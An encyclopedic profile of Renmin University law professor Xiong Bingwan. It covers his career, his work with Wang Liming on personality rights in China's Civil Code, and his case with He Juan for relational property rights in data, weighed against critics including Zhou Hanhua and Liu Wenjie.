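# Xiong Bingwan (熊丙万): career and work on private law, data and the digital economy

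## Who is Xiong Bingwan, and what has his career been?

Xiong Bingwan (熊丙万) is a professor at Renmin University of China Law School in Beijing. He trained in private law, which governs relations between private persons and firms and chiefly covers property, contract and tort (civil wrongs). He has become a leading advocate of property rights in data. He believes a firm that lawfully collects data should have rights in it that strangers must respect, and that the content of those rights should depend on who is dealing with whom.

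The question matters to the Chinese state as well as to lawyers. In 2020 China's leadership named data a factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *How China Is Turning Data into Capital* (2026) gives a further reason for the interest: developers of the most advanced AI systems have largely exhausted the open web as training material, and the scarce data is now held by firms and institutions, in forms such as industrial records, paywalled databases, and machine and sensor readings. A factory can't sell its records with confidence until it is clear what rights the buyer gets and who else can object. Xiong's articles propose rules to settle both points.

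He also presents the subject abroad. In April 2026 he spoke in Rome, with four discussants, on *The evolving regime of data ownership in People's Republic of China* (Roma Tre University, 2026). The organisers used "ownership" as a convenient English word, but in his own articles he rejects full ownership as the model for data.

### Training and posts

The European Law Institute's profile *Bingwan Xiong* lists an LLB, LLM and LLD (bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees in law) from Renmin and an LLM from Harvard. According to a CV on X-MOL, a Chinese directory of academics, Xiong studied at Renmin from September 2002 to July 2011, spent the last of those years at Harvard as a visiting researcher in East Asian legal studies, and stayed on for the LLM, which he finished in June 2012. The CV also lists a postdoctoral fellowship at Renmin's School of Economics from September 2011 to August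 2014. Its first ten months overlap with the Harvard degree, so either he did both at once or one of the dates is inexact.

The fellowship was in institutional economics, which studies how rules such as property and contract affect what people make and trade. His later work reflects this training. The European Law Institute lists his fields as civil law, digital law, and law and economics, which studies how legal rules affect incentives and costs. His case for data property relies heavily on transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a counterparty, checking rights, bargaining and enforcing a deal.

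Neither profile gives the date of his appointment to the law school or his promotion to professor. He was working there by 2018, when Renmin named him an outstanding class adviser and the law school gave him an award for research. More teaching honours followed, including a nomination for the university's ten model teachers in 2021. In 2022 he received a Beijing title for teachers who include political education in their ordinary courses.

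Most of the research prizes listed on X-MOL come from bodies of civil lawyers and competitions for younger scholars. China's civil law society gave him its Tong Rou fund award every year from 2019 to 2021. The China Law Society gave him a third prize in its Dong Biwu awards for young legal scholars in 2020 and a nomination in 2021, and the Supreme People's Court gave him an award for a practical research project in 2019. The earliest prize listed is a first prize in 2017 for a paper at the annual meeting of the national society for network and information law, so he was already writing for internet lawyers six years before his main article on data property. He later sat on that society's council and on the council of a Beijing society for the law of obligations (contracts, torts and other duties that one private party owes another).

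*数据确权* ("Confirming Rights in Data"; Xiong and He Juan, 2023), one of his two main articles on data, also lists him as a researcher at Renmin's Research Centre for Civil and Commercial Law (民商事法律科学研究中心). The record of the other, *论数据要素市场的基础制度体系* (Xiong and He, 2024), which is about the basic institutions of a data market, gives the same affiliation. He Juan, who co-wrote both, was a doctoral student at the law school when the first appeared. The centre, as its name indicates, works on civil law and commercial law (the law of companies and trade). Author notes from Donner, a Dutch bookseller, list Wang Liming, president of the Chinese Civil Law Society, among the centre's researchers and name Shi Jiayou as its executive director. Wang and Xiong also co-wrote a 2021 article about personality rights, which protect a person's life, body, name, portrait, reputation and privacy.

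Two public grants supported the data articles. The 2023 article is an interim result of a major project of the National Social Science Fund (number 18ZDA146) on personal data protection and the system of data rights in the age of big data. The 2024 article acknowledges project 72342010 of the National Natural Science Foundation, which also funds economics and management research. An acknowledgement does not show that an author led the project, so Xiong's part in running either one is unclear.

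Outside the university, Xiong serves on expert groups for the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and for the Beijing municipal government, according to the European Law Institute. Both bodies make rules in his field. The regulator oversees data security and personal information, and Beijing adopted its own data policy in 2023. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Interpretation of the Implementation Opinions on Better Leveraging Data as a Factor* (2023) describes a call for faster pilot programmes on data property rights and on sharing the income from data. Membership gives Xiong a way to reach officials, but no public evidence shows that a particular rule from either body came from him.

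### The Civil Code and Article 127

A civil code is a single statute containing the general rules of private law, including those that determine who owns a thing, what makes a contract binding and who pays for an injury. For decades China had these rules in separate statutes. The national legislature, the National People's Congress, enacted the opening part of a code, the General Provisions, in March 2017. It adopted the full Civil Code on 28 May 2020, which took effect on 1 January 2021.

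A code matters for data mainly because it decides which rights bind third parties. Suppose a mapping company licenses its traffic data to a carmaker under a contract that forbids the carmaker to pass the data on. If the carmaker does so anyway, the mapping company can sue it for breach, but has no claim under the contract against a third firm that ends up with a copy, because that firm never agreed to the contract. A property right would bind the third firm too, just as the owner of a stolen bicycle can claim it from someone they never dealt with.

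Data entered Chinese private law through Article 127 of the 2017 General Provisions, which the Code kept under the same number. Its one sentence provides that where other laws protect data and online virtual property, those laws apply. The drafters recognised data as something private law should protect but left the means to later legislation. Xiong and He call the article declaratory. It does not identify who holds a right, which acts infringe that right or what the remedy is.

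*The Dispute Between Personal Information and Data in Chinese Law* (2024) points out that the Code also treats data and personal information as two independent objects. The separation matters because one record can be both. The law protects a customer's interest in her telephone number as personal information, but a retailer's table of a million such numbers, with purchases attached, is also data in which the retailer has an economic interest. Most of the difficulty in this field comes from such records, because any right given to the retailer must preserve the customer's rights.

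Article 127 refers to other law, but Cheng Xiao of Tsinghua University, in *On Enterprise Data Rights Theory* (2024), finds that property law, contract law, intellectual property law and unfair-competition law together protect enterprise data only in part. For example, a website that publishes restaurant reviews for anyone to read gives up the secrecy that trade-secret law requires. A complete list of every review it has received may also lack the degree of originality in selection or arrangement that copyright in a collection requires.

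Courts still had to decide such disputes, and Xiong and He collect the different terms they used for what they were protecting. In a suit by the microblogging platform Sina Weibo against the networking app Maimai, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court found harm to a "competitive interest", a term from unfair competition law that stops short of property. A Hangzhou court hearing the shopping platform Taobao's case against a company named Meijing wrote of a competitive *property* interest. A Shenzhen court, in a dispute between the firms Gumi and Yuanguang, went further and called data intangible property.

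Local legislatures also regulated data. According to Xiong and He, Shanghai's data regulations protect property interests that arise from processing data and give private parties rights to use, process and dispose of data they have lawfully obtained. Other places regulated the use of data without addressing property. A firm trading across provinces could therefore face different rules, and the national article provided no way to choose between them.

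### The Twenty Data Measures

The central leadership took up the question in 2022. A reform commission approved a draft on 22 June, and in December the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a joint opinion on basic institutions for data. It is usually called the Twenty Data Measures (数据二十条) because it has twenty points. The lawyers Xia, Xie and Wu (2024), in *“三年行动计划”发布*, date it to 2 December and describe its four parts on property rights, circulation and trade, the distribution of income, and governance, including security.

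The property part of the Measures avoids naming a single owner. As Zhang Xinbao, another Renmin law professor, explains in *产权结构性分置下的数据权利配置* (2023), the Measures sort data into public, enterprise and personal data. They call for separate rights to hold data resources, to process and use data, and to manage data products, so different parties can have different rights in the same data. For example, a hospital might hold a set of scans while a software company has the right to analyse them and sell the resulting tool.

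As Xiong and He quote it, the seventh point calls for full protection of the lawful interests of information sources (the persons or firms that the data describes or comes from) and reasonable protection of a processor's control over data it lawfully holds. They read the second part as policy-level recognition of a general property right for the data holder, meaning the firm or other body that lawfully collects or processes data and controls it. That reading favours their own position. The text supports a protected interest in control, but a court would still need to know against whom the holder can enforce it and with what exceptions.

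A judge cannot get those answers from the Measures, because they are policy. In China the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass statutes, and the Legislation Law reserves the basic institutions of civil law to them. An opinion from the Central Committee and the State Council sets goals for ministries and local governments and carries great political weight, but it does not itself give one company a right to sue another. In *Data Property Rights* (2023), Shen Weixing of Tsinghua calls turning the opinion's policy language into legal language an urgent theoretical challenge. According to an abstract from the business school CEIBS, *Defining, Unbundling and Allocating Data Property Rights*, the new types of rights lack good definitions, which makes them harder to implement.

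Legal scholars took up the drafting problem quickly. When the law journal *法学研究* ran three articles on it in 2023, the editors, in their note introducing Liu's *数据产权的法律表达* (2023), noted agreement that rights were necessary and should go first to whoever produces the data. The contributors still differed on what to call the rights, what powers they contain and how to arrange them. The 2024 article by Xiong and He deals entirely with the conversion into workable law. It covers the allocation of rights in each relationship, the roles of data exchanges and registries, contract rules on pricing and on data derived from other data, and the uses a holder must tolerate.

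Officials have since filled in some of the detail without a new property statute. Chang Tsi & Partners' *A New Breakthrough* (2025) reported that China released its first guiding cases on data rights in 2025. Guiding cases are decisions that the Supreme People's Court selects for lower courts to consult. On 4 July 2026 the National Data Administration, which oversees data policy, released trial guidelines for registering data property rights. They contain the definitions that the Measures lacked. In the translation by Japan's trade-promotion agency, JETRO's *データ財産権登録業務指針（試行）* (2026), the right to hold covers keeping lawfully obtained data oneself or entrusting it to someone else. The right to use covers processing, combining and analysing data to improve a business or create derived data. The right to manage covers providing data to others, paid or free, by transfer, licence, capital contribution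 or security.

Xiong and He used these same three labels (hold, use and manage) in 2023, when the Measures still had the longer phrases about resources and products. Xiong's vocabulary is now close to the official one, but this is weak evidence of influence, since many scholars were shortening the same phrases. The guidelines are also based on older statutes. Their first article cites the Civil Code and the laws on data security, personal information and cybersecurity, but no law on data property.

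So far, registration mainly gives a firm a record of its claim. China IP Law Update's *China's National Data Administration Issues Draft Guidelines for Data Property Registration (Trial)* (2026) noted that the draft proposed no new enforcement right, though a certificate might help a company list data on its balance sheet or borrow against it. China IPR's *Data as Intellectual Property* describes parallel registration systems under the intellectual property office, the National Data Administration and the Ministry of Finance. Firms still sue under unfair-competition law, and courts accept certificates from the intellectual property system as preliminary evidence in those suits.

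## How did his work on private law lead him to technology?

In 2018 Xiong published 《实用主义能走多远?》 ("How Far Can Pragmatism Go?") in *Tsinghua University Law Journal*. Its subtitle describes a new way of thinking about private law, led by American property scholars. The article covers an idea on which his later case for data rights depends, which is that the law standardises property rights by fixing their content in advance, so that other people needn't learn the terms of each case. When Xiong and He wrote about data in 2023, they cited the article for its review of how standardisation works with physical things.

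His earlier research was more conventional. Xiong (2011), in *论商事留置权* ("On the Commercial Lien"), wrote about a merchant's right to keep a trading partner's goods until the partner pays. Merchants who deal with each other often build up a running balance of debts, so the goods held need not come from the same deal as the unpaid bill. Xiong was already asking how far an arrangement between two parties should affect a third, and he argued that the lien should not cover goods that turned out to belong to someone else, even if the merchant took them in good faith.

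### Why property comes in fixed forms

Two people can put almost anything into a contract, but property rights come in a short list of forms, such as ownership and mortgage, that private parties can't add to. Civil lawyers call this principle the *numerus clausus*, or "closed number". The American scholars Thomas Merrill and Henry Smith found in *Optimal Standardization in the Law of Property* (2000) that common-law countries followed the same principle without having a name for it, and gave an economic reason for it.

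Merrill and Smith defend a fixed list of property forms because new forms burden people outside the deal. Suppose the owner of a camera could sell someone a right to use it every winter, and that right bound whoever bought the camera later. Both parties might be happy with the arrangement, but everyone buying a second-hand camera would then have to check for such a right, even if the camera had none. Merrill and Smith call this burden a measurement cost, and the pair who created the right impose it on others without bearing it themselves. A fixed list also has a drawback, because it frustrates people with a good reason to want something unusual. On this account, the law should add a new form of property only if the frustration it saves its users outweighs the checking it imposes on everyone else.

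Xiong and He also draw on Merrill's later work, including *Property as Modularity* (2012), for the point that an owner's right looks different depending on who is on the other side. They see property as governing relations between people, so they ask what each kind of person needs to know. A passer-by needs only the simple rule to keep out of a house unless invited, and the law should standardise that rule heavily. A bank considering a loan against the house needs to know whether it is already mortgaged, which a public register can show. Co-owners know each other and can make their own arrangements, so the law mainly has to cover what they failed to settle. When someone deals directly with the owner, the law's standard terms only fill gaps in their agreement. Civil-law systems usually put these last rules in contract law, though they too help to settle who may do what with the house.

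Chinese-speaking scholars have been less convinced than American ones that closed lists are efficient, according to Zhang Wei (2013), in *物權法定的效率問題再思考*. Zhang objects that Merrill and Smith may have overlooked rules on good faith. If a buyer who could not have known about the winter right takes the camera free of it, buyers have little reason to search, and the burden on outsiders shrinks. Zhang also warns that a list that changes too slowly can leave resources unused. The first objection has less force against the version of their argument that Xiong adopted, because good-faith rules protect buyers, while his simplest and most rigid rule is for strangers, who aren't buying anything. The second is harder to answer for a new kind of asset, because legislators who fix the wrong form early may be stuck with it.

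Chang and Smith (2015) found in *The Numerus Clausus Principle, Property Customs, and the Emergence of New Property Forms* that civil codes are often stricter as written than as courts apply them, since judges in several jurisdictions have let custom create new forms of property.

The European Law Institute also lists a monograph by Xiong, *The Foundation of Private Law: From Individualism to Collaborationism*, but gives no date for it.

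### From contact lists to personality rights

Other civil lawyers were turning to technology at the same time. Yu Chengfeng (2017) wrote *第三波法律全球化背景下的中国民法典编纂* for a conference that a Renmin institute convened in May 2017. Yu argued that a civil law built around tangible things was giving way to one built around information, and that China's code should make room for property in information.

Xiong had reached the same subject by 2020, when he and Bao Xiaoli published an article on the data in contact lists. Ownership of a contact list is complicated because the phone's user compiles it and an app may copy it, but the names and numbers identify other people. Bao and Xiong described the relationship between the individual and the collector as "partnered". They concluded that letting individuals alone decide what happens to the data would be unworkable and socially inefficient. This summary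 comes from *Personality Rights in China’s New Civil Code* (Wang and Xiong, 2021), which approaches technology from the individual's perspective.

Wang and Xiong presented an early draft at a Michigan Law School conference in October 2019, and Chang was among the scholars who commented on it. The paper discusses the decision by China's legislators to give personality rights their own book in the Civil Code. Codes in the European tradition have books on matters such as property, contract, succession and tort, and leave most injuries to reputation or privacy to tort law. Wang and Xiong argue that China's legislators added the book because Chinese people had come to expect more protection for non-material interests and because technology had put those interests at greater risk.

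The first reason rests on a theory of needs, in which people who are short of food worry about food and start to care about dignity and respect as they become richer. Wang and Xiong's main example is privacy, which they describe as a recent idea in China, where villagers knew how many eggs a neighbour's hen had laid. The word for privacy, 隐私, sounds almost the same as 阴私, which refers to intimate or shameful matters, and this made it harder for lawyers to defend privacy as a right.

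They trace its legal protection through four stages:

- The 1986 General Principles of Civil Law did not mention a right to privacy. In 1988 the Supreme People's Court allowed damages for a violation, but only if it harmed the victim's reputation.
- In 2001 the court recognised privacy as an interest in its own right. A victim still had to show a serious, malicious violation that also harmed the public interest.
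- The 2009 Tort Liability Law listed privacy as a right alongside life, health and reputation, and the 2017 General Provisions kept it there.
- The 2020 Civil Code devoted a whole chapter to privacy and personal information.

For evidence of rising demand, they searched China Judgments Online, the official database of court decisions. On 5 February 2020 it held 89,482 judgments containing the word "privacy", only 26 of which courts had decided before 2009. These counts are a poor measure of how quickly privacy disputes grew. The Supreme People's Court opened the database in 2013 and began requiring courts to post most of their judgments in 2014, so older judgments of every kind are scarce. A keyword search also picks up cases in which nobody complained about privacy, such as a divorce heard in closed court. The share of each year's published judgments in which someone sued over privacy would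 be a better measure.

Even that share wouldn't separate cause from effect. Wang and Xiong write that listing the right in 2009 brought a new wave of cases, so some of the growth resulted from that change in the law and can't have been the reason for it. The count better supports their narrower point that by 2020 judges had enough experience of privacy disputes to inform a detailed chapter.

### Why tort law was not enough

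Lawyers in the nineteenth century developed personality rights as a defence, largely in response to press photography. If someone publishes your picture without permission, you can sue for damages. Wang and Xiong think this approach leaves out licensing, which is much of what people now do with their names and faces.

Suppose an actor lets a drinks company put her face on its bottles. If another firm copies the picture, tort law can help her. It helps much less if she and the drinks company disagree about whether the licence covers television, or if she wants to end it. Article 1021 of the Civil Code requires courts to interpret disputed terms of a portrait licence in favour of the person pictured, and Article 1022 lets her end the licence for good reason. She can't completely transfer the underlying right to her portrait. New York's highest court was much stricter in *Shields v. Gross* (1983),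 where it held a model to the consent her mother had given for photographs of her at age ten.

These rules give a business something it can use, while the individual keeps a claim that continues to bind the business. Xiong's later proposals for data have a similar structure. The Code also allows people to donate organs and tissue but bans selling them. Wang and Xiong support the ban partly because a market would put pressure on the poor. They recall that thousands of low-income villagers in Henan contracted HIV at illegal blood-collection stations in the early 1990s.

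### Internet, data and biomedicine

Wang and Xiong then examine how well the new book handles three areas of technology. Their main concern with the internet is reputation, because attackers can stay anonymous, readers judge a person from fragments of information, and those fragments stay searchable permanently. They cite a study of 204 internet-related personality cases from 2017, of which 155 involved reputation and 64 involved portraits, with some involving both. Their chief example is the "human flesh search", in which users work together to identify someone and publish personal details. In the first such case reported to have reached a Chinese court, a man lost his job and was physically assaulted after users published his name, address and phone number along with news of his affair. The courts held that an extramarital affair, however immoral, is a private matter.

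Damages come too late in such cases, so Wang and Xiong welcome Article 997, which lets a court order someone to stop before a full trial. Such orders were already available under the Civil Procedure Law, which the writer Yang Jiang used in 2013 to stop an auction of letters by her late husband, Qian Zhongshu. The Code makes them more prominent, which may encourage more people to seek them. It leaves open whether public figures should get less protection than everyone else, and Wang and Xiong expect courts to work that out.

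The chapter on personal information was a larger change. It defines the term broadly, lets people see and correct their records, and requires whoever holds the records to keep them secure. But a firm may pass on information without consent if nobody can trace it back to a person. The legislators avoided some contested points, including whether people have a general right to have their information erased or moved to another service. A Beijing court had refused to recognise a "right to be forgotten" in 2015, when a man asked the search company Baidu to stop linking his name to a former employer with a bad reputation.

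Wang and Xiong respond by treating a person's legal interest in information as an umbrella over separate claims, such as claims to access, copy or correct it. They think the availability of the disputed claims should depend on context. A job seeker wants employers to see her profile, while someone who has stopped using an app wants it to delete everything. Here Xiong differs from Smith, one of his American sources. *Property and Information* (2025) credits Smith with rejecting the popular metaphor of property as a "bundle of sticks", a loose collection of separate rights. Wang and Xiong's article acknowledges a Renmin grant for studying the "bundle of rights" over personal information. Xiong adopted the Americans' idea that strangers need simple rules, but he kept the idea that several people can hold different rights in the same thing.

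Wang and Xiong are most cautious about biomedicine. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that babies had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited. Article 1008 of the Code requires written consent, official approval and an ethics review for clinical trials, and Wang and Xiong read it as covering this kind of gene editing. Article 1009 requires research relating to human genes and embryos to respect health and ethics, but it is unclear how far "relating to" extends. They ask, for instance, whether it covers engineered viruses.

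The Code also doesn't settle who has rights over frozen embryos. After a couple died in a car crash in Jiangsu in 2013, leaving four embryos in a hospital, the husband's parents sued the wife's parents to inherit them. The trial court held that embryos cannot be inherited. The appeal court avoided the word "inherit" and gave both sets of parents the right to look after the embryos and decide what happens to them. Scholars still disagree about whether an embryo is an ordinary object, a special one or something else. Data poses a similar difficulty for judges because it is new and valuable but fits none of the forms on the list.

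Wang and Xiong rely on Article 990, which protects other interests arising from personal liberty and human dignity, to cover risks that no one has foreseen. They suggest that it might even help people against the state. Some local courts had been using Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to publicise the names of people who ignored judgments. Wang and Xiong consider the shaming disproportionate and think a debtor could at least try to challenge it under this clause.

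### Did the rights need a separate book?

Liang Huixing, a prominent civil lawyer, was the strongest opponent of the new book. He and others argued that it broke with the structure China had borrowed from the German Civil Code. Because the opening part of China's code already lists people's civil rights and the book on tort supplies the remedies, they thought the new book could only declare rights that existed anyway. Liang also warned that copying the separate book on personality rights in Ukraine's code might lead to a "color revolution" like the upheaval there in 2014.

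Wang and Xiong answer the political point by noting that Chinese scholars had proposed a separate book well before Ukraine adopted its code. On structure, they mostly refer readers to other work, including two of Wang's own articles. The book's detailed rules give them a better reply. For example, the rules on ending a portrait licence do more than declare a right, and they fit badly in tort law. But legislators could have put those rules in the book on contracts and the pre-trial orders in procedural law. Wang and Xiong therefore argue persuasively that China needed the rules, but less persuasively that the rules had to be in a single book.

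Liang's complaint also applies to some provisions. Wang and Xiong themselves call the article on sexual harassment largely declaratory because it does not define harassment. Courts had already disagreed about whether sexual innuendo counts as harassment.

Wang and Xiong warn against overestimating the book and say that its effect will depend on future judgments. They use facial recognition as their test case. A law professor had sued a wildlife park in eastern China under consumer law for making visitors submit to face scans. A later plaintiff could rely on the Civil Code instead, but the Code protects a face scan no more strongly than a phone number, so Wang and Xiong could not say whether this would improve the plaintiff's chances. Legislators acted before the courts had settled the matter. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, set stricter rules for a new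 category of sensitive information that includes biometric data.

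## Why does he think data should be property, and what do his critics say?

By the end of 2021, Chinese law gave individuals a detailed set of claims over their personal information but was much vaguer about the firms that hold that information. Xiong and He Juan took up the firms' position in a 2023 article in *法学研究* (the *Chinese Journal of Law*), arguing that opponents of data property have misjudged how firms would use it.

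### The objections he answers

Some critics think data is too indefinite to own. A live feed of bus positions changes every second, nobody knows in advance what it will be worth to a buyer, and several firms may have helped to produce it. Xiong and He reply that property law only requires that an asset be distinguishable from others. Under Article 396 of the Civil Code, a factory can mortgage its present and future equipment, materials and stock as one changing pool. A lender can also take security over a dedicated deposit account whose balance changes. A data feed is identifiable in the same way if its holder controls the server, encrypts the contents or marks them with a digital fingerprint.

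They worry even less about uncertain value. Buyers of ordinary goods cope with it through samples, trial periods and rights of return, and most buyers of data are firms that can analyse a sample. They can also compare the price with the cost of getting similar information elsewhere. A sample is a better guide to a table of past sales than to a data feed that may get worse next year, but buyers face that risk whether or not the seller has a property right.

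A more serious worry is that property rights would stop data circulating. Xiong and He think critics believe this because they focus on scraping, the automated copying of data from a website or app, and neglect trade by agreement. A firm whose competitive edge depends on its data won't sell it whether or not it is property, but clear rights help firms that do want to sell, because buyers have less reason to fear that someone else has a better claim.

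They expect data holders to ignore copying without agreement when it helps them or does no harm. Universities rarely object when a website collects their published admissions and employment figures. The rival navigation services Amap and Baidu Maps often copy from each other, since neither gains much of a lead by it. But they concede in a footnote that such tolerance is uncommon and that most competitors would rather forbid copying, so the map example is weak evidence for their view.

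Their better argument is that a commercial user who values the data enough will pay for it. They accept that some uses will disappear because the price exceeds the user's gain, but they expect few such losses because both sides are professionals who can bargain. That is plausible for one buyer and one seller, but less so when a buyer needs data from hundreds of holders.

Other critics say property is unnecessary because contracts and conduct regulation are enough. Under conduct regulation, courts decide case by case whether a firm may take or use data, usually under unfair-competition law. Xiong and He answer that a judge who forbids a rival site to copy restaurant reviews has already divided the uses of those reviews between the two firms. In their view, this is effectively a property right, but courts create it case by case and only after a dispute has arisen. Until the ruling, a rival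 may copy the data without knowing whether a court will allow it, while the holder spends money on blocking software or shows the public less of its data.

They also think these critics confuse cause and effect. Data holders sue under competition law because they have no property right to rely on, so the number of such suits doesn't show that competition law works well. Contracts aren't enough either, because a seller must have something to sell before the parties can agree on terms.

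Xiong and He claim that treating data as property would save money on guarding data, checking who has rights in it and negotiating deals, and would reduce losses when a business partner fails. They infer these savings from court cases and from how firms are likely to behave, but do not measure them. Useful evidence would include how much websites spend on blocking scrapers and whether they spend less after a clear court ruling.

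### Different rights against different people

Xiong and He reject a single "data ownership" right because other people usually have rights in data from the moment a firm collects it. They instead apply the theory from Xiong's 2018 article that the less two parties know about each other, the more the law should fix in advance.

| Who the data holder is dealing with | How much the law fixes | What rights result |
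|---|---|---|
| Strangers | Most of the content | Rights to hold, use and manage the data. Without consent or a legal ground, nobody may access, copy, alter or delete it, or interfere with the holder's use or trade. |
| Third parties to a deal | A moderate amount | Exclusive or non-exclusive rights to use or manage the data, which a public register can show |
| Co-producers | Little | Parallel rights for each to use and manage the data and keep the income, unless they agree otherwise |
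| Contracting parties | Default terms only | Whatever the parties agree, with the law filling gaps |

The second row covers a problem that is less common with physical goods. Suppose a weather company sells an insurer the exclusive use of its hail records, then licenses the same records to another insurer. Because the company still has a copy, the second insurer can't tell that the exclusive right has already been sold. A register would let the second insurer check first, and would give the first a fair basis for enforcing its exclusive right.

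All these rights have limits. The people and firms that the data describes keep their existing legal rights. Anyone may make fair use of public data without permission or payment. A dominant firm that abuses its position may have to do business with others, and public bodies may demand data when they have legal authority and a public need.

Xiong and He want fair use to be broader for data than for other property, because a few firms can gather so much of it. They would let an online shopkeeper copy large numbers of reviews of similar shops to improve her own marketing. They also want the law to set the limits on data property rights as exceptions. But courts would still have to decide what counts as "fair", so some of the uncertainty that Xiong and He blame on conduct regulation would return.

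### When a cloud provider goes bankrupt

Xiong and He use bankruptcy to show what property rights in data add. Suppose a haulage firm stores five years of delivery records with a cloud provider and keeps no other copy. The provider goes bankrupt owing the firm 60,000 yuan for unused storage, and ordinary creditors receive a tenth of what they are owed.

China's bankruptcy law lets people take back property that the bankrupt firm possessed but did not own. If the haulier has a property right in the records, it can recover all of them. It would still get only 6,000 yuan of its prepayment, because that is an ordinary debt.

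Xiong and He warn that without a property right, the haulier may have no legal basis for taking the records back. The bankruptcy administrator might treat them as the provider's assets and sell them. If the haulier could prove the records were worth two million yuan, it would receive 200,000 yuan and lose the records. It would face a similar risk if a creditor enforced a judgment against the provider's assets.

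Conduct regulation is little help here because nobody has competed unfairly. However, Xiong and He cite no case in which a Chinese court refused to return a customer's data, so the size of the risk is unclear. The haulier could also keep a backup, though this wouldn't stop the administrator from selling the other copy. A narrower reform might be enough. In 2013 Luxembourg changed its bankruptcy rules to let customers recover data from a failed cloud provider, without creating a general property right in data.

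### When two firms produce the same data

A courier and an online logistics platform may both hold the same parcel records. If they haven't agreed who gets what, Xiong and He would let each use and license the records without asking the other. They think ordinary co-ownership fits badly because firms that deliver parcels together produce data as a by-product and have no obvious shares to divide, whereas people who buy a lorry together usually know what each of them paid. Letting both firms license the records also makes them compete as sellers, which lowers the price. The Shanghai Data Exchange already has a similar rule in its standards.

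The rule applies only if both firms hold the data. In 2017 the courier SF Express cut off the platform Cainiao's access to pick-up data from parcel lockers. Xiong and He see that dispute as mainly about what the firms' cooperation agreement promised. The State Post Bureau brokered a settlement, so no court ruled on the dispute.

Under parallel rights, one holder may publish the data and let everyone copy it, which can destroy its market value for the others. Xiong and He accept this result because the data was a by-product for everyone involved. The only limit they set is that a holder must not infringe the others' trade secrets or similar existing rights.

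Their argument works well if the courier would have collected the records anyway and never planned to sell them, but less well once the courier has found buyers and hired people to serve them. A platform that earns its money from advertising could then publish the records just to hurt the courier. Even if it never does, the courier can't promise anyone exclusive access, so buyers will pay less. The two firms could prevent this by contract, but Xiong and He want a default rule because many firms don't think about data in advance.

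Chinese patent law offers a compromise. Unless they agree otherwise, co-owners of a patent may each use the invention or grant non-exclusive licences, sharing the licence fees, but they need everyone's consent for most other steps. A similar rule for data could let each holder use and license it, but require consent, or at least notice, before one holder gives it away. This would delay the public release of some data but protect firms that had begun to invest in selling it.

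### From rights to a working market

Xiong and He's 2024 article in *学术月刊* (*Academic Monthly*) addresses the default terms for data contracts, which the 2023 article left to later research. It argues that contract law should settle whether particular data is lawful to trade, how the parties set a price, which rights pass to the buyer and who has rights in anything made from the data. For example, if an insurer licenses the haulier's records and uses them to map accident risks, a default rule would decide whether the haulier has any claim to the map.

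The 2024 article also calls for a clear division of work between exchanges, registration offices and firms that provide data services. It treats access as part of distributing the benefits of data fairly, so it pairs firms' property rights with clear rules on fair use and compulsory dealing. It recommends a reasonable definition of public data and fair conditions of access to it.

### The case against property

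Zhou Hanhua of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argues broadly against data property in *数据确权的误区* ("Misconceptions about Confirming Data Rights", 2023). He starts from a distinction that the American scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed drew in 1972. Under a property rule, anyone who wants something must get the holder's consent and agree on a price. Under a liability rule, they can take it without consent and pay compensation set by a court or other outside body.

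Property rules work best when bargaining costs little. Zhou gives the example of Chinese farmland, where plots have clear boundaries and contracts clear terms, so registering farmers' rights helped them trade. Many firms, by contrast, collect, combine and reuse the same data at once. A self-driving car can generate one to five terabytes of data an hour and still need data from others. Zhou concludes that bargaining in advance would cost too much, so only liability rules are practical, whatever the law calls the right.

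He also argues that existing law already protects data more strongly than a liability rule would. Consent requirements and criminal penalties protect personal information, and criminal law also covers break-ins to firms' computer systems. Zhou cites a survey of courts in Zhejiang province from 2016 to mid-2021. Courts found unfair competition in nine of the ten civil data disputes that ended in judgment. The province's courts also issued 708 criminal judgments involving data.

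These figures show that data holders have some protection, but not that it is adequate. Ten cases are very few, and firms may sue only when they expect to win. Of the criminal judgments, 464 concerned offences against personal information, which reveal little about a firm's commercial interest in its data.

Zhou's other main argument is that divided rights lead to underuse. When many people can each block the use of something, it may go unused, as when a drug developer needs permission from dozens of patent holders. The American scholar Michael Heller called this the "tragedy of the anticommons" in 1998. Zhou thinks data property would have this effect because individuals, platforms and processors would all have rights in the same data. He notes that the European Union considered a property right for data producers in 2017, but dropped it after wide opposition and turned to rules that require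 data holders to share.

He also thinks China's data exchanges have had weak results because they separate data from the business that makes it useful, and he doubts that unclear rights are the cause. He points out that Microsoft closed two of its own data marketplaces in 2017.

Xiong and He do not answer Zhou by name in their article, which came out one issue after his in the same journal. Part of Zhou's criticism does not apply to their scheme. Co-producers with parallel rights can't block each other, and individuals would keep their rights over personal information even if firms had no property right. For private data, a buyer already has to ask whoever controls the server.

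Zhou's argument is more convincing for public data. A start-up that wants to compare prices from 200 websites might need 200 permissions under Xiong and He's scheme, unless a court accepted its copying as fair use, and a few refusals could ruin the service. But a liability rule does not settle who gets the haulier's records when the cloud provider fails, or which insurer may use the hail data. The case for property is therefore stronger for trade and bankruptcy than for information anyone can read online.

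### Wang's and Liu's alternatives

Supporters of data property also disagree about its form. In *数据何以确权* ("How to Confirm Rights in Data", 2023), Wang Liming, Xiong's co-author on personality rights, proposes two tiers of rights. The person or firm the data comes from keeps its existing rights, which generally take priority over the processor's property right in the collection as a whole. On the review site Dianping, for example, diners would keep their rights over their personal information, while the site would have a property right in its body of reviews. A restaurant could look up, copy and correct its own entries but generally couldn't demand their deletion.

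Wang's position is close to Xiong's, but Wang gives the processor rights to hold, use, profit from and dispose of data. Wang thinks a right to "manage" data is too narrow because it doesn't clearly cover destroying the data. Xiong and He give holders a weaker power of disposal because the law often requires firms to keep records for the benefit of the people described in them.

Liu Wenjie of China University of Political Science and Law prefers a single right that includes control over access, copying, use and disposal. Liu objects that separate rights could become useless. If one firm bought the right to possess a dataset and another bought the right to use it, the second might be unable to access the data. This is less of a problem for Xiong's scheme, because the first collector starts with all three rights.

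Liu and Xiong differ more over public data. Liu would generally allow automated copying from an open website if the copier doesn't break through technical barriers, though using the copy to replace the original service could still be unfair competition. Xiong and He would treat large-scale copying as an infringement unless the holder consented or the use was fair. Liu would also give the data in a private WeChat account to the user, who decides what to create and delete, rather than to the company that runs the app.

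### Where the dispute stands

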